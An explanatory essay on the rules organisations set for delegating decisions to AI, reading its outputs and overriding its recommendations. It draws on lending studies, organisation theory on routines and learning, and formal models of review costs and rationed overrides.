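# How organisations govern delegation to AI, the reading of its outputs and the overriding of its recommendations

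## The three kinds of rule and why they matter

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) in its work needs rules for three decisions. A delegation rule sets which tasks or cases the AI handles and how much authority it has. An interpretation rule defines what an AI output means and what someone must check before using it. An override rule specifies who may set aside an AI recommendation, on what grounds, and what they must record. Some of these rules are in policy manuals and some are in software settings, but many are only habits that staff pick up from one another. All three kinds apply as much to statistical models that score loan applications as to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

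Lending is a convenient place to see the rules at work, because lenders record each decision and learn fairly soon whether the borrower paid.

### A loan application from start to finish

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang Province, China. Its loan officers made every decision from 2016 to 2020. An AI system then replaced them, deciding without human intervention from 2021 to mid-2023. When a regulatory cap on interest rates prevented the system from offsetting a high risk with a high rate, it rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow as it wished. The company therefore hired new loan officers and let them make the final decisions.

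Under the current process, the business owner applies through an app, a website or a branch, and a customer officer helps with the form and collects the financial statements. The AI system combines these with more than 20,000 variables of its own, some of them from the central bank's credit registry, and produces a due-diligence report. In it, the system recommends approval or denial, as well as an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends denial. A loan officer reads the report, meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, then decides and files a report on the decision.

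Under the delegation rule here, the AI analyses every application, but officers make all the final decisions. Under the interpretation rule, the AI's report is advice, which the officer follows up with a meeting. Officers can approve a loan even when the AI recommends denial, as it had for 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. The data cover only approved loans, so they do not show how many recommended denials the officers followed. The override rule lets officers depart from any part of the recommendation and leaves a written record when they do. Officers also changed the loan terms. On average, they approved 161,846 yuan where the AI had recommended 126,947, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17.

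The evidence on whether this helped is mixed. The officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have on 52% of the loans, but some very bad results meant that they earned less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The AI's results are hypothetical. Chen and colleagues scale each borrower's actual drawings and repayments to the amount that the AI recommended, which assumes that the borrower would have repaid the same share of a smaller and more expensive loan. For applications that the AI recommended denying, the main calculation compares two ways of making the loan, so it is better evidence about the officers' terms than about whether they should have lent at all.

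### What changes when one rule changes

The lender changed how it delegated decisions, but interest-rate regulation changed too, so the effect of the new rule alone is hard to determine. Experiments isolate the effect better. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on riskier and more complex ones.

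An organisation can also leave the delegation rule alone and change how people read the output. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) varied the override rule. All the lenders in their experiment, who extended trade credit to business customers, saw recommendations from an automated system, and half received extra discretion to deviate from them. On average, the lenders with extra discretion had larger reductions in credit risk.

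A rule's effects also depend on the policies around it, such as how staff are evaluated. On 1 July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate of officers' past approvals when it evaluated them. Their power to override did not change. After the new policy began, the facts officers gathered themselves added more value, and personal connections did less harm. Fatigue and complexity did more harm, perhaps because each loan now required more thought.

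Readers can learn very little about these rules from a label such as "human in the loop". In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) summarised what 13 supervised banks told it about their use of AI. In credit scoring, the AI generally supported a human decision, except on small retail loans, where some banks automated the decision. But the banks understood the human role in different ways, and in some cases it amounted to explaining the decision to a customer who asked, which involves almost no overriding.

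### Private information, automation bias and algorithm aversion

The best reason to let a person override an AI is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person knows and the AI's data do not contain. One officer at the Chinese lender noted that an applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another recorded a supply-chain credit arrangement whose details were missing from the online credit report. Economists call much of this "soft" information because it is hard to put into numbers. It seems to be lost when the officer is far from the borrower. UCLA Anderson Review summarises research that linked loan applications to the location of the officer who handled them. Remote officers were more likely to deny a borrower, although the borrowers were no riskier, and credit scores and other standard figures explained less of what local officers approved. Once an officer has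 typed private information into a decision report, a later model can in principle learn from it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. A bank officer would show the same bias by holding the half-hour meeting and then signing whatever the report recommended.

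Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm performs better than the person. Chen and colleagues mention that officers may also override the AI to demonstrate their value and keep their jobs. An observer could easily mistake this for algorithm aversion.

These concepts are distinct in theory but hard to tell apart in a case file. An override may come from a fact the AI lacked or from distrust, and an acceptance may follow a check or no check. Only outcomes can separate them, and a refused loan has no repayment record. Chen and colleagues partly address this by coding the loan officers' comments. Officers contributed more to profit where their comments contained soft information, but when the researchers put all their measures into one regression, soft information supplied about 10% of its explanatory power, compared with 38% for cognitive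 constraints such as complexity and fatigue. At this lender, then, the difficulty of the work explained more of the variation in officers' results than the soft information that justified having officers.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, which deals with credit scores, treats frequent overrides as a sign of mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives. It also warns that overrides can lead to unlawful discrimination. The 61% figure fits the mismatch explanation fairly well, since the company brought its officers back because the model refused too many people. It is less clear whether the company should adjust the model or keep it and let officers go on correcting it.

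### Routines, in the manual and in practice

Organisation theorists call the handling of a loan application a routine, meaning a repeated, recognisable pattern of actions that several people or systems in an organisation carry out. This definition is close to the wording in *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016), which counts objects as well as people among the participants, so an AI system can be a participant too.

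The theory rests on a distinction that Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect of a routine is its general pattern, what people mean by "how we do loans". The performative aspect is what particular people do at particular times when they carry out the routine. Feldman, D'Adderio and Salvato (2014), in *Dynamics of Organizational Routines*, put written rules in a separate "material" aspect, along with equipment. So a lender's credit policy, its officers' shared sense of what an AI denial means, and what one officer does with one denial can all differ from one another.

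In the Chinese data, performances varied under a single policy in ways that reading the policy would not reveal. Officers contributed less to profit at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were close, and in the half hour before dinner.

Variation is also how routines change. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, described routines that changed as participants responded to the results of earlier rounds. Such changes sometimes reflect learning, but Feldman and colleagues point out that a variation can also survive because it is easier, more familiar or more fun. An officer who discovers that nobody queries a two-line comment may well keep writing two-line comments, which changes the routine without anyone learning more about lending.

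An older line of thought treats routines as an organisation's memory. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that a firm stores its working knowledge chiefly in its routines and retains them mostly by performing them. Files help, but they cannot hold everything a practised group knows how to do. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) built on this idea a theory in which organisations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Newcomers get the lesson without having lived through the events behind it, so routines can outlast the people who made them.

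If an organisation keeps its skills by using them, a delegation rule can also make it lose them. Nobody at the Chinese lender judged a loan application for more than two years, and the officers who resumed the work in 2023 were new hires. If Nelson and Winter are right, much of the old skill had probably gone by then, except for whatever survived in records or in the model.

Levitt and March were pessimistic about learning in general, and some of their warnings apply directly here. Organisations often declare that an exception sets no precedent, which keeps the routine stable but prevents it from incorporating the lesson. A bank treats an override this way when it files it and never looks at it again. Levitt and March also describe "superstitious learning", in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misread the link between action and result. In a boom, when most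 borrowers repay, nearly any override rule will seem to work. In a "competency trap", an organisation gets so practised at an inferior procedure that it never gains enough experience with a better one to see the benefit.

### Why the rules are a strategic matter

The business argument is that when competitors buy the same model, as they often can, any difference in their results has to come from their data, their staff or how they use the model. Costello and colleagues' trade-credit experiment is a small demonstration. The lenders received recommendations from a system supplied by an outside platform, and their results still varied with how much discretion they had. Levitt and March made a related point about older technologies. The studies they reviewed suggested that a technology's spread depends less on imitation than on how well it fits the organisation, and that organisations discover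 and shape this fit through learning.

The premise is weaker in banking. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops had built their credit models in-house, and the Chinese lender holds patents on its models. A bank with a better model than its rivals has an advantage that does not come from override rules. The argument applies better to general-purpose AI, because many firms rent the same system from the same few suppliers.

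Rules for AI agents have to cover actions as well as recommendations. A credit model's recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent may send the message, change the record or edit the code itself. The organisation therefore has to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval and who can stop the rest. The Straits Times column reports that Amazon requires more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. It also notes the difficulty that agents speed up the work while people still have to review it. There is separate evidence on how carefully people approve agents' actions.

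### The claim and its rivals

Together, these points suggest a bolder claim, that the routines for delegating to AI, interpreting it and overriding it have become the main place where an organisation learns. Organisational learning here means change in an organisation's routines and shared knowledge as a result of experience. Levitt and March use "routines" so broadly that the term includes technologies and beliefs. In that sense an AI model is itself a routine, and the claim is close to true by definition. The claim is testable only if "routine" has the narrower meaning of a pattern of action, separate from the model and from what any one person knows. Theories of how AI changes learning differ on how to make these distinctions.

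One rival view is that the learning happens in individual skill. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* reports interviews, mostly at very large companies, which found that the lessons of particular projects had ended up in employees' minds, among other places. If employees' minds are the main place, a lender whose best loan officers leave also loses its knowledge of when to distrust its AI.

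The lessons may instead go into the model, in which case overrides are mainly training data, and the officers' routine matters only for the quality of the corrections it yields. None of the 13 European banks lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, but Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the banks' reviewers feed corrections back to improve the model. They caution against generalising from so small a sample. Software can also hold lessons as rules. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a service team for pump systems that transferred AI results into its rule-based software. The team also learned informally, while a formal reporting system governed what reached the departments that design and build the pumps. A good deal of learning can evidently take place around an AI system without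 reaching the whole organisation.

The last rival account is that the learning happens at the AI supplier rather than within the organisation. A supplier with access to corrections from many customers may improve its model faster than any one customer improves its habits, and that customer's competitors then get the improved model too.

The four accounts make different predictions. When experienced staff leave, an organisation should keep most of its lessons if they are in its routines, but not if they depend on individual skill. When a new model replaces a retrained one, lessons that existed only in the old model should disappear, while a good routine for checking outputs should carry over at least in part. If suppliers do most of the learning, firms that use the same model should get increasingly similar results, however carefully each firm has written its rules.

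## Organisation theory on AI, routines and learning

An organisation learns from experience only if its people or systems sometimes do things differently and somebody notices the results. Organisation theorists have studied for several years how AI affects both conditions. Their papers consist mostly of definitions and arguments, illustrated with a few company cases. This work is good at identifying which part of a routine an AI system takes over, but much weaker at estimating the size of any effect.

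### Who sets the procedure and who acts

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, sort technologies by the part they play in a routine. Every routine has a protocol, meaning the procedure or criteria for the task, and someone or something has to choose an action in each case. With older tools, people set the protocol and chose the action. Newer technologies can do either or both, and the paper calls the resulting mixture of human and machine choice "conjoined agency", which has four forms.

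| Form | Who sets the protocol | Who chooses the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A loan officer works out a repayment schedule in a spreadsheet |
| Arresting | People | Technology | A smart contract pays a supplier as soon as the delivery record arrives |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A credit model learns which applicants are risky, and an officer decides |
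| Automating | Technology | Technology | The same model approves and rejects applications by itself |

*Building net-native agreement systems* (2022) describes smart contracts as agreements that code enforces automatically. They fit the arresting form well because people write the terms and nobody decides afterwards whether to pay. The Chinese lender moved from the automating form to the augmenting form when it brought loan officers back.

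Murray and colleagues argue that the forms differ in how a routine changes at a given moment and in how it responds to feedback over time. Much of the difference depends on who can depart from the procedure and who can rewrite it. With an assisting technology, an officer can try something new on any case, so the routine can drift and improve through small departures, as Feldman described. An arresting technology prevents such departures. The smart contract pays for a damaged delivery if the record shows that the goods arrived, and will keep doing so until someone rewrites the code. The routine changes in occasional jumps, and only if complaints reach someone with the authority to change it.

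With an augmenting technology, the routine can change both when developers retrain the model and when officers depart from established practice. If approvals rise after an update, it may be hard to tell whether the model has become more lenient or the officers more trusting. With an automating technology, the routine can change whenever new data arrive, without anyone deciding that it should. But the system responds only to feedback included in its data and objective. The Chinese lender had to change its delegation rule to approve more applicants.

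Override rules therefore work differently in each form. When people choose the action, they override the AI by choosing differently. When the technology chooses, someone has to build in a way to stop it or a trigger for escalation, which passes the case from the AI to a person. An AI agent may plan its own work and update records freely but wait for approval before it sends a payment, so it is automating for the first two actions and augmenting for the payment. For agents, the scheme works better when applied to each action than to the whole system.

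The scheme also leaves out power. Fisher and Fleming (2025), in *Competing with smart machines*, interviewed and observed UK passenger train drivers, who work alongside semi-automated systems, and their managers. The work required exhausting levels of stamina. Managers also threatened drivers with the imminent arrival of driverless trains, and drivers responded by trying, often unsuccessfully, to perform like robots. These drivers nominally share agency with a machine, but a driver who feels that pressure may be reluctant to depart from what the machine would do.

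### Who decides first

Murray and colleagues' scheme does not settle the order in which people and AI should work. In 2019, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared human and AI decisions on five factors:

- how precisely the organisation can specify what it is looking for
- whether people can interpret the decision and how it came about
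- how many alternatives there are
- how fast the decision must be
- whether the same inputs lead to the same decision each time

Shrestha and colleagues used this comparison to derive several ways to combine the two. Full delegation to AI suits decisions that have a precise objective and many alternatives and must be made quickly, provided that nobody needs each decision explained. Screening card payments for fraud is a typical case.

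If there are many alternatives but the final choice needs explanation or judgement, the AI can narrow the options before a person chooses. A model might cut a thousand job applicants to twenty for a manager to interview. But the manager never sees the other 980, so they can override the model only on the twenty. The Chinese lender avoided this problem because its officers saw every application, though they had to hold a meeting for each one.

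The reverse order, with the person first, makes sense when people are needed to define a few sensible options and data can help compare them. Managers of a shop chain might propose four sites and have a model forecast sales at each. The model compares only those four, so it cannot find a better site that the managers left out.

In an aggregated decision, people and AI judge the same case and the organisation combines their answers, for example by a vote or a weighted average. This is slow, but it can be worthwhile when people and AI tend to make different mistakes. A credit committee could count the model's score as one vote out of five. That would work much less well if the members saw the score before voting, because their votes would then partly repeat it. So an aggregation structure needs an interpretation rule about who sees the output and when.

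The five factors leave out how much harm a mistake would do. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk instead. In one of its examples, an AI agent at One NZ, a telecoms company in New Zealand, turns marketers' requests into database queries that select customers for a campaign. The logic is clear and errors do little harm, so the AI does most of the work, and the time needed has fallen by 60%. Another agent recommends how to manage power use in the network, but people make that decision because it involves trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience. The two decisions might look fairly similar on speed or number of alternatives, but the consequences of an AI error differ a great deal between them.

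### How machine learning could narrow experience

These structures concern the quality of the next decision. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) focus on later learning, and argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that an organisation may have less to learn from its decisions if it hands them to a model. Balasubramanian uses hiring to explain this argument to a general audience in *AI and Machine Learning*.

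Suppose twenty managers in a firm each choose five people from a hundred applicants. The managers have had different careers, so they look for different things, and a few will take a chance on somebody with an unusual CV. Over the years the firm sees how these choices turn out. Its managers also learn why a certain kind of recruit does well, in which teams that holds, and what it implies for other decisions such as promotion. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu call these causal, contextual and general knowledge, respectively.

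Now the firm replaces the managers with a model trained on its past hires. The model estimates the most likely outcome for each applicant in the same way in every department, so differences between managers no longer affect the decisions. Most of the unusual hires disappear too, because an applicant who resembles nobody in the data is unlikely to score well. Nobody has to work out why one applicant is better than another, so knowledge of causes and contexts stops growing. The firm gets fewer surprising results, and fewer of its people could make sense of them. This outcome is called learning myopia, an excessive focus on what is close at hand. Retraining may make it worse, because the next model will learn from people the last one picked.

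The argument depends on variation in human decisions being informative. The slump before dinner at the Chinese lender was one such variation, but the lender could learn very little about lending from it. Twenty managers may also share the same prejudices. Even when their decisions differ in useful ways, the firm learns nothing unless somebody compares the results.

The firm can also use software to vary its choices deliberately. It could have its model accept a small random share of low-scoring applicants and record how they do, which would be a cleaner test than twenty managers following their instincts. So machine learning doesn't have to narrow experience, although it probably will if the firm always takes the top five scores. Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, found in simulations that machine learning can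 reduce an organisation's need for people to explore new ideas.

Balasubramanian acknowledges that the research did not consider generative AI, and that newer tools may absorb more of people's experience and knowledge. A language model can at least work with an unusual CV unlike any in the firm's records. But that may not restore variety if every department and every competitor consults the same model.

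### Moving between automation and augmentation

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu analyse what happens when a model replaces people. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that organisations are likely to move back and forth between automation, in which a machine takes over a task, and augmentation, in which people work closely with the machine on it. Their "augmentation" is broader than Murray and colleagues' "augmenting" form. They respond to three popular business books that advised managers to favour augmentation over automation, arguing that the two cannot stay separate for long because each tends to lead to the other.

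For a task with known rules, such as processing expense claims, a firm can program the rules and automate the task. Nobody can write down the rules for most managerial tasks, so experts have to work them out with the system. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, experienced human-resources managers spent a year with an AI system looking for reliable predictors of job performance and removing biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At Symrise, a fragrance company, an AI system used a database of 1.7 million fragrances to find connections between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients. Master perfumers spent two years checking these connections, and the company then let the system generate ideas for formulas by itself.

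Automating one task then led people and the system to work together on the tasks around it. Symrise's perfumers now enter the customer's requirements, adjust them when they see the results, choose a formula and refine the doses with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Automation also may not last. If a bank begins to need data-science skills that rarely appear in its existing employees' records, its assessment model will get worse, and people will have to help rebuild it.

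The worry about variety applies less clearly to Symrise, where the system searched more widely than the perfumers could and produced more novel formulas. The perfumers still chose among them, so the company gained options and kept human judgement about which were good. A hiring model that makes the final choice does not combine wider search with human judgement in this way. Raisch and Krakowski take both company cases from other publications, and neither case compares the company with a similar firm that did things differently. The cases therefore illustrate the cycle but do not show how common it is.

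Raisch and Krakowski warn that a firm that automates too eagerly may lose the people or skills it needs to change course. Augmentation is also risky because it is expensive and often fails, and managers who have spent heavily on it may respond to failure by spending more. Raisch and Krakowski recommend moving deliberately between automation and augmentation while people keep overall responsibility for the process. In practice, a delegation rule would need to include the conditions for taking a task back and a way of keeping people able to do it.

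Gerlach and Lange (2026), in *Fading Memories*, are less confident that people will be able to step back in. Traditional rule-based software preserves knowledge because it keeps applying the rules that people once gave it. A machine-learning model preserves knowledge less reliably because its predictions get worse as conditions move away from its training data. Engineers call this model drift, and people have to repair the model when it happens. Gerlach and Lange argue that repeated cycles of use and repair can speed up the loss of the organisation's knowledge. This might happen in hiring, for example, if the managers who repair the model after several years of automation have assessed few candidates themselves. They may then judge the new version by how closely it matches the old one. Workplace studies provide more direct evidence on lost skill.

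Raisch and Krakowski expected people to stay involved partly because a machine could perform only the task for which its developers had trained it. That reason no longer holds well, because general-purpose models now write code, analyse documents and answer customers without separate training for each job. Their other main reason, that people must set the objectives and answer for the results, does not depend on what models can do. The Stockholm School of Economics summarises Krakowski's more recent argument as a challenge to the idea that AI is useful only for automation and efficiency.

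### Can rivals copy an AI that fits the firm?

If the work of fitting an AI to an organisation never quite ends, firms that do it well might gain an advantage over those that only buy the same model. Kemp's *Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence* develops this idea into a theory of "situated AI", meaning AI whose freedom to act is limited by the firm's experience, structure and relationships.

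Kemp starts with three weaknesses of AI as a source of competitive advantage. It is generic, because the same kind of algorithm, given similar data, will produce much the same logic at Spotify as at Pandora. It is explicit, because everything it uses must be stored as data or formulas on a computer, which a hacker or departing employee can take. It is myopic, because an algorithm takes little account of anything beyond its task. A budget airline's pricing model might correctly calculate that a passenger would pay $2,000 for a short flight, without factoring in what that price would do to the airline's reputation for low fares.

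Kemp proposes a remedy for each weakness. "Grounding" means choosing what experience the AI learns from. A design firm can train a model on its own drawings, and Booking.com experiments with special deals for some customers to discover preferences that rivals' data may not reveal. "Bounding" means limiting what competitors' AI can learn, for example through confidentiality agreements. Universal Music tried this when it asked Apple Music and Spotify to stop bots from collecting data on their platforms. "Recasting" means continually adjusting the AI and the routines around it so that they suit each other and the firm's strategy. Rules on delegation and override are mainly a form of recasting.

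Kemp points out that unique data are not enough to protect a firm's advantage, because models trained on separate data may still behave alike if the firms' customers do. Kemp expects more protection from supervised learning, in which people label examples with the right answer. The labels carry expert judgement that the experts may be unable to explain, and a rival would have to assemble a similar group of people to reproduce it.

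This is plausible for the process of building a model, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it gets much of the benefit of the experts' judgement without the experts. The same problem arises with routines. A competitor that hears of a rule letting the AI approve loans below a certain amount, or of a form for recording overrides, can easily copy it. A shared sense of which recommended denials deserve a second look is much harder to copy. If the firm manages to write that sense into software, its decisions become more consistent, but the knowledge is again in a form that somebody can take.

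Habits that are hard for rivals to copy can also be hard to copy within the firm. Raisch and Krakowski note that human involvement makes augmentation so hard to replicate that every initiative is a new learning effort. A bank with excellent habits for overriding AI recommendations in one branch may therefore struggle to establish them in another. A habit can also be unique but not good, as Levitt and March's competency trap suggests. And competitors may not need to copy the routine if next year's general-purpose model does the job better.

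Situated AI could still give a firm a temporary advantage, most likely where a group's unwritten judgement matters and the next model does not make that judgement redundant. But if newcomers cannot learn how the group interprets the AI's outputs before its experienced members leave, this account is close to the rival view that organisations keep their lessons in individual skill.

### Does intelligent technology make organisations less intelligent?

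Some recent writers worry that AI will crowd out the conversation people need to learn how a group works. In *Organizational learning lens* (2025), Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas examine how digital technology can open up new ways of learning and still reduce an organisation's intelligence. In an interview for Texas McCombs' *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, Jarvenpaa describes organisational intelligence as the ability to adapt and bring the organisation along, and treats collective learning as a social process.

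Jarvenpaa identifies several ways in which the technology can weaken it. People may treat a document or an AI answer as knowledge without knowing who recorded it, when and why. Faster answers leave less time for curiosity and hunches. Someone may feel during a presentation that something is wrong, for example, and a group can often put such a feeling into words only by talking. Teams may also fail to check answers together. A marketing team might remember that a similar campaign ran into unexpected trouble, while the model has no record of it. She recommends discussing outputs, looking for what they leave out, and having the language model question its users to see how well they understand its answer. All of these could go into an interpretation rule, although they use up some of the time the AI saved.

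The evidence for the worry is limited. The interview opens with a survey in which 95% of organisations reported no return on their AI investments, but high costs or unsuitable projects could explain a poor return as easily as weak learning could. Jarvenpaa says that people and machines together do better than either alone in the long term. The Chinese lender's results give little support to that claim, since the officers' terms earned slightly less on average than the AI's would have.

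Dariusz Jemielniak argues more sweepingly that AI systematically erodes organisational rationality. A central concern is "reflexive judgement", the capacity to question one's own premises and notice when familiar categories no longer fit. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that this argument compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. Organisations staffed entirely by people often correct errors without questioning the assumptions behind them. Przegalinska cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which described how an organisation's ordinary procedures and culture can keep people from recognising that something is going wrong.

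Przegalinska also objects to generalising from failures. One well-known healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their medical need, which was misleading because use of healthcare differed by race. Przegalinska sees this as a reason to choose better measures and audit for bias, but as little evidence about algorithms in general. Formal systems can also help an organisation to reflect, because people can examine and compare the systems' decisions more easily than private human judgements.

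The reply is persuasive against Jemielniak's general claim but weaker against Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu, whose argument does not require people to be wise. A firm can still learn by comparing twenty mediocre managers who make different mistakes, but it may have nothing to compare if it applies one good model everywhere. Przegalinska's evidence on conformity is a stronger objection to their argument, because the organisation has less variety to lose if training, hierarchy and office politics have already led managers to think alike.

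### Where the arguments run out

Lee, Sturm and Lee, in *Unlocking the Impact of Machine Learning on Organizational Learning*, describe the debate as largely theoretical, with inconclusive predictions, and are gathering evidence from listed American companies. The disagreements are mostly about amounts. A model may remove both useful differences between people and random error, and no definition of a routine can show which effect is larger. A firm may lose some skill each year that it automates a task, but whether this matters depends on how often it needs to take the task back.

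Much of the available data also concerns individuals rather than organisations. *AI-human learning systems* (2025) points out that researchers have paid much attention to how AI affects individuals on isolated tasks, but that this is not enough to predict AI's indirect and longer-term effects in organisations. For example, if an employee writes a better report with AI, colleagues may or may not learn anything from it.

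Before delegating a task, a firm could settle part of the question by having several people decide the same fifty cases independently, comparing their answers and reasons, and later checking the outcomes. If they mostly agree, a model will not destroy much variety. If they disagree and some turn out to be right for reasons missing from the data, the firm should try to keep that variety.

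## Formal models of overriding and of learning from overrides

Formal models replace general worries about careless checking or lost skill with stated costs, probabilities and motives, from which researchers can derive consequences. The models can show that an effect is possible and which assumptions produce it, but not how often those assumptions hold. A surprising result often depends on one condition that a real organisation could change.

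### What a review step is worth

Take an insurer whose AI system assesses claims and whose staff check each assessment before the insurer pays. Averaged over all claims, the value of that check is

value per case = (errors caught × cost of an error) − (correct outputs wrongly overturned × cost of overturning one) − cost of the review

Suppose an insurer's AI is wrong in 2% of cases and each error that gets through costs $5,000. Reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the correct outputs, at $500 each, and every review costs $20. If they catch half the errors, they save 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50 a case. Wrongly overturned outputs cost about $5 a case and the review costs $20, so the insurer gains about $25 a case. If they catch only 15% of the errors, they save $15 and the insurer loses about $10 a case. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 25%, so an organisation needs at least a rough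 estimate of its reviewers' catch rate. Tests of people approving AI agents' actions can help provide one.

Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, questions the common assumption that adding human oversight is always the safe choice. In the insurer's case, the assumption fails whenever reviewers catch less than a quarter of the errors. It can also become false when the model improves, even if the reviewers perform as well as before. With a new model that is wrong in only 1% of cases, reviewers who still catch half the errors gain the insurer only about five cents a case.

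The average error rate can hide cases that are well worth reviewing. Suppose the AI is confident about 80% of the claims and wrong on 0.5% of them, and unsure about the rest and wrong on 8%. The overall error rate is still 2%. If reviewers catch half of the errors, reviewing a confident case loses about $12 and reviewing an uncertain one gains about $175. Checking only the uncertain fifth is worth about $35 per claim received, compared with $25 for checking everything. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) arrived at a similar policy, which automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones together with the AI's prediction. They also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, which makes reviewing those cases worth even less. The policy works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well.

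The formula treats the catch rate as fixed and counts only the money at stake in the present case. It leaves out the value of what the organisation learns from a review.

### Rationing a limited number of overrides

The formula evaluates each override separately, but people can often override only a limited number of times before they run out of places, time or a manager's patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with such a limit. In each period, two households need one housing place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, but the other household might benefit more. The caseworker sees how much extra welfare an override would produce and has a fixed number of overrides to use before the last period.

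Using an override now means not having it later. Let W(t, k) be the extra welfare the caseworker can expect from holding k overrides with t periods to go. Then

W(t, k) = the average, over possible gains, of the larger of W(t − 1, k) and gain + W(t − 1, k − 1)

The first option is to save the override, and the second is to use it. W is zero when no periods or no overrides remain, so the caseworker can calculate every value by starting from the end and working backwards. The best policy is to override whenever the gain is at least

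threshold = W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1)

which is the amount that one more override would add to the caseworker's future results.

Suppose a caseworker has two cases and one override, and the gain from overriding is 0 half the time and otherwise 2 or 10 with equal chance. Saving the override for the second case gives an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, so the threshold in the first case is 3. The caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 and take a gain of 10. This policy yields 4.75 on average, against 4.5 for overriding at the first positive gain. With three cases left and one override, the threshold rises to 4.75. In the last case it falls to zero, because an unused override is then worthless. A bank that gave its officers a monthly quota should therefore expect some trivial overrides at the end of the month.

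If all the gains were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be 300 instead of 3. The caseworker would still pass up the smaller gain and take the larger, so the override rate would not change. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the override rate is the same across any family of distributions whose members differ only by stretching or shifting. Shifting has no effect because it adds the same benefit to both households, and the gain from an override is the difference between their benefits.

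The shape of the distribution does affect how often a caseworker should override. If the gains are 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10, the average and the threshold of 3 stay the same, but the caseworker should now accept either gain, so the chance of an override in the first case doubles from 25% to 50%. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations with 20 periods and five overrides, a caseworker who faced rare, very large gains saved most overrides until late, while one who faced fairly even gains used them at a nearly steady rate. Two teams with the same limit may therefore override at very different rates and both be right. To judge whether a team overrides too much, a manager would have to look at what the overrides achieved.

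The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a scoring tool, the researchers had to reconstruct a default. They trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 household characteristics, and counted any departure from its prediction as discretion.

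Caseworkers' use of discretion varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would put a household in a shelter against the prediction were 19% lower. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. The odds of a decision against the prediction, in either direction, were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Such decisions were less common in November, December and June than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

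These patterns fit the model, but they also fit simpler explanations. Anyone would use transitional housing more freely when more of it was available. Households that wait over a weekend may arrive on Monday with more unusual needs, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. The records don't include the gain from each override or an explicit budget. Some apparent overrides may also be errors in the decision tree, although trees of other depths gave similar estimates. The data are so far weak evidence that caseworkers ration their overrides, and they don't show how people respond to a limit on overriding an AI.

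The model also assumes that the caseworker knows the gain before deciding and has nothing to learn. In most organisations, people find out only later whether an override helped, and often they never do.

### Which outcomes an override rule hides

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels problem" to cases like this, where earlier decisions determine which outcomes get into the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.

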